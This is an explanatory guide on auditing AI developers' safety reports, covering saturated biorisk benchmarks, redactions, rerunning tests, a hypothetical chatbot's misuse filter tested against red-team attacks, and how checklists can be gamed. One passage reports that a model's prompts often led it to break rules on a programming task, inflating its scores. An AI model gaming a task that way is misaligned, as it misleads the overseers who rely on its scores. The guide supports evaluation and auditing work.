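For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". A test is saturated when models already do so well on it that it reveals little about them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly.

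In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic used LAB-Bench again with the same threshold but didn't repeat its earlier remark about the test. Stein-Perlman pointed this out in a footnote to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three tasks but fell well short on the one about figures, and Sonnet 4 was approaching the baseline, so neither model reached the threshold. Anyone who read only this card would take that as evidence of safety, not knowing that Anthropic had already rejected the test for this purpose.

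The omission shows that the public record is inconsistent and that Anthropic didn't explain why. It doesn't show that Anthropic hid a dangerous result, since the scores are in the card, or that LAB-Bench affected any decision. Opus 4 received the stricter safeguards anyway. A test that no longer ruled anything out could have mattered more for Sonnet 4, which didn't receive them, but Anthropic didn't name LAB-Bench in its summary of the reasons. It named virology tasks, expert attack testing and the planning trial.

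There are innocent explanations too. The writers may have reused the description of the test and dropped one sentence, or Anthropic may have changed its mind because models were still weak on figures. Anthropic called a different virology test saturated in the same card, so it wasn't avoiding the subject altogether. An auditor could settle most of this by asking whether LAB-Bench counted toward the decision on Sonnet 4 and, if so, what had changed since the previous card.

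Anthropic still used LAB-Bench, with the same threshold, for Opus 4.5. In that model's card, it said that a set of AI research tasks was no longer useful for ruling out danger. It also explained that it had dropped two versions of a programming task because its own prompts had often led the model to break the rules, which inflated the scores. A similar sentence about LAB-Bench would have answered the auditor's question.

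### Redactions and absent subjects

For each redaction, an auditor should log where it is, what kind of material is missing, the company's reason, who has seen the original, and whether a conclusion depends on that material. Larch's "[Test details removed]" gives no reason, and an auditor can't tell from it whether the missing details concern dangerous biology, which would be a good reason to redact, or just the number of testers, which would not.

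If a company names someone who has seen the material missing from its report, an auditor at least knows whom to ask. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results on biological and other weapons, but said it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

Absent subjects are harder to find because nothing in the report marks where they are missing. The best method is to check the new report for each heading in the framework and the previous report. Larch's paragraph, for example, does not cover chemical weapons, name anyone who approved the release, or mention monitoring afterward. These subjects may be elsewhere in the card, so the auditor should search the whole document before logging them as absent.

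Samadi has sensible rules for these gaps. An unreported subject earns little or no credit, even if the company may have done the work privately. A redacted subject can earn partial credit if the company explains what it removed and why, and if readers can still follow the argument. An auditor may mark a subject "not relevant" only if the document's stated scope excludes it.

A framework can also explain why a report leaves out some tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the company's policy requires full testing only for a model that is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. The policy defines this as at least four times the effective computing power in relevant tests, or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. The explanation is clear, but an outsider can't check it without unpublished figures, so the auditor should accept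 the reason and log the figures as unverified.

### Requesting evidence and rerunning tests

An auditor should send Larch specific questions, because a request for "more information about testing" may get a vague or promotional answer. The auditor should ask which version scored 31 on the virology test, with which tools and how many attempts, and request the records of every other run of the test. For the filter, the auditor should ask for the text of the 20 attacks, the names of the people or firms that wrote them, and which customers can use the model without the filter.

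*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's September card, shows how an auditor can check a report using only public evidence. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare weapons experts. They then listed their reasons for uncertainty, including that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, with only three on chemical weapons.

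The reviewers also suspected that one automated test gave the model too small a computing budget. Human participants had two to three hours for an RNA sequence design task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour and that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. That estimate is rough, since pay and tokens alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computing, or justify the limit. Any of these would help, and Anthropic could justify the limit in a paragraph.

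An auditor can use simple arithmetic to check how much a conclusion depends on the control group's score. In the Claude 4 trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the control group scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 acceptable. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also thought the result was too close to rule out danger. Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, so the control group would have had to average 15% for the ratio to reach the limit.

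Rerunning a test takes more work, and outsiders can rarely repeat one that uses private questions or an unreleased version of the model. Public benchmarks are easier to rerun, but the results often differ. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same standard knowledge test because the testers used different software.

Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen public tests on three models and compared each answer with the official records. On one test, the data had been reordered, so the same instructions selected different questions. On another, the official record for one model contained only blank answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored low. So when a rerun doesn't match the official record, an auditor has reason to look at individual answers before accusing anyone of misreporting.

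### What stays unverified

Suppose Larch answers all of the auditor's questions. The score of 31 came from the released version, which could refuse questions and had one attempt at each and no search engine. A version without refusals, tested as thoroughly as the first chatbot, scored 61. Two employees wrote the 20 attacks. Some business customers have permission to switch off the filter. With Larch's consent, the auditor hires new testers, who make 100 attacks on the released chatbot, of which three succeed.

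| Step | The claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| As printed | The filter prevents people from misusing Larch 2 to make biological weapons |
| After checking what it covers | The filter does so for customers who have it switched on |
| After tracing it to the test | The filter stopped 20 attacks by two employees |
| After the calculation | If the attacks were independent, similar ones succeed less than about 14% of the time |
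| After the rerun | About 3% of the outside testers' attacks succeed, so ten independent attempts have about a 26% chance |

Larch's original result was probably genuine, since a filter that lets through 3% of attacks still has a 54% chance of stopping 20 in a row. The mistake was to claim from that result that the filter prevents attacks.

The claim about capability fails more clearly, because 61 is well above the experts' 40. The claim of low risk might still be true, but without either of these supports, Larch needs a new argument to show it.

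The auditor still can't tell whether Larch deleted other test results, whether customers always get the version the testers attacked, or how well a better-funded attacker would do. The auditor lists each of these gaps in the final record with a reason, such as "the company refused", "no method exists" or "not enough time", so that the next auditor knows which ones are worth trying again. The auditor should also distinguish in the record between evidence they checked and statements they accepted on the company's word.

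### Tools for tracing claims

Samadi's templates follow almost the same order as the procedure above. The short one fits a single paragraph of a card, and the long one adds details such as test conditions and a suggested revision. The auditor scores eight categories from 0 to 4, with the largest weight (18 out of 100) on safeguards and residual risk. The auditor separately labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low.

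Keeping the label separate from the score is the best feature, because a company can clearly describe evidence that nobody else has seen. Samadi's worked example, OpenAI's promise to publish information about its test results, gets 61 out of 100 with medium confidence. The total is less useful than it looks, because Samadi says the weights are approximate and a second auditor might well give different marks. The templates also cover only public documents, so the requests and reruns have to come from elsewhere.

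*Evaluation Cards* automates some of the work of checking public test scores. Its software checks whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit. Auditors can use these checks to quickly find scores worth rerunning, though a 5% gap on a small test can be due to chance. The software can't determine whether a score supports a conclusion about safety.

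The scores for this software come from records in the *Every Eval Ever* format. Each record lists the result's source, the model, the settings and the scores, and can include every question and answer. An auditor could use those questions and answers to see whether Larch's 20 attacks were really different. But the format doesn't run any tests, and companies can leave fields empty. On average across the 31 kinds of source in the database, only 23% of results include the temperature, a basic setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

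The fourth tool comes from Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. They found 74 claims in the GPT-5 card and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. They then drew diagrams that link a requirement to OpenAI's strategies and evidence. Two people extracted the claims and resolved their differences with a third person in about ten hours of meetings.

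The result helps an auditor see where the evidence is thin. Twenty-nine of the 74 claims concerned one requirement about chemical and biological abilities, while the evidence on fairness came from a single benchmark. About half of the evidence on chemical and biological abilities concerned safeguards, so OpenAI's case would be seriously weaker if those safeguards failed. Eight requirements often shared the same claims, so one faulty test could affect several conclusions.

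However, the researchers reconstructed the requirements, and at least two look wrong. One is that GPT-5 should have "little to no" chemical or biological capability. But in the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI treats the more powerful version as highly capable in this area, as a precaution, and relies on safeguards. Another is that the model should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities", although OpenAI's framework lists self-improvement as a risk. An auditor who relied on these paraphrases would test OpenAI against promises it never made. Khuu and colleagues linked each claim to the original text, so readers can catch such errors.

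### Will developers write for the checklist?

A company that knows the questions in advance can write satisfactory answers without improving its tests. Suppose Larch adds this sentence to its card: "Our safety board reviewed these results, and we will monitor the filter after release." Under Samadi's scheme, an unsupported statement scores one out of four. Governance and monitoring each have a weight of 12, so if the card previously covered neither, the sentence adds 6 points to Larch's total even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

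Samadi acknowledges this danger and tells auditors to score the connections between items rather than the presence of words. For example, a report has to connect a threat to a test, and a safeguard to the remaining risk. This makes a checklist harder to game, but a fluent writer can still invent connections.

A better defense is to ask for specific claims that could turn out to be false. For example, a checklist could ask how many attacks the testers made, who the testers were and how many attacks worked. Larch would then have to report that two employees made 20 attacks and none worked, whereas a vague paragraph would be enough if the checklist only asked whether the company discusses residual risk. To satisfy the specific checklist, a company has to disclose what readers need. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards* takes this idea further and ties each performance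 claim to the version of the data, the testing script and a digital fingerprint of the run. It estimates that the first card will take 4 to 10 hours. It also invites readers to explain how they would game the format, which anyone who designs a checklist should do.

Companies can game numbers as well. If auditors demanded 299 failed attacks, enough to bring the bound down to 1%, Larch could have a program reword one weak attack 299 times. The formula would still give a bound of 1%, but an auditor who read ten of the attacks would notice the repetition in minutes.

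*Evaluation Cards* gives no grades or rankings, which probably reduces the incentive to game it. But it scores the completeness of each benchmark's documentation from 0 to 1, and filling the fields with useless text could raise that score.

Working without a checklist would be worse, because an auditor who follows the report's outline will focus on the subjects the company chose to cover and can easily miss one it left out. The checklist's questions can be public as long as the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will check.
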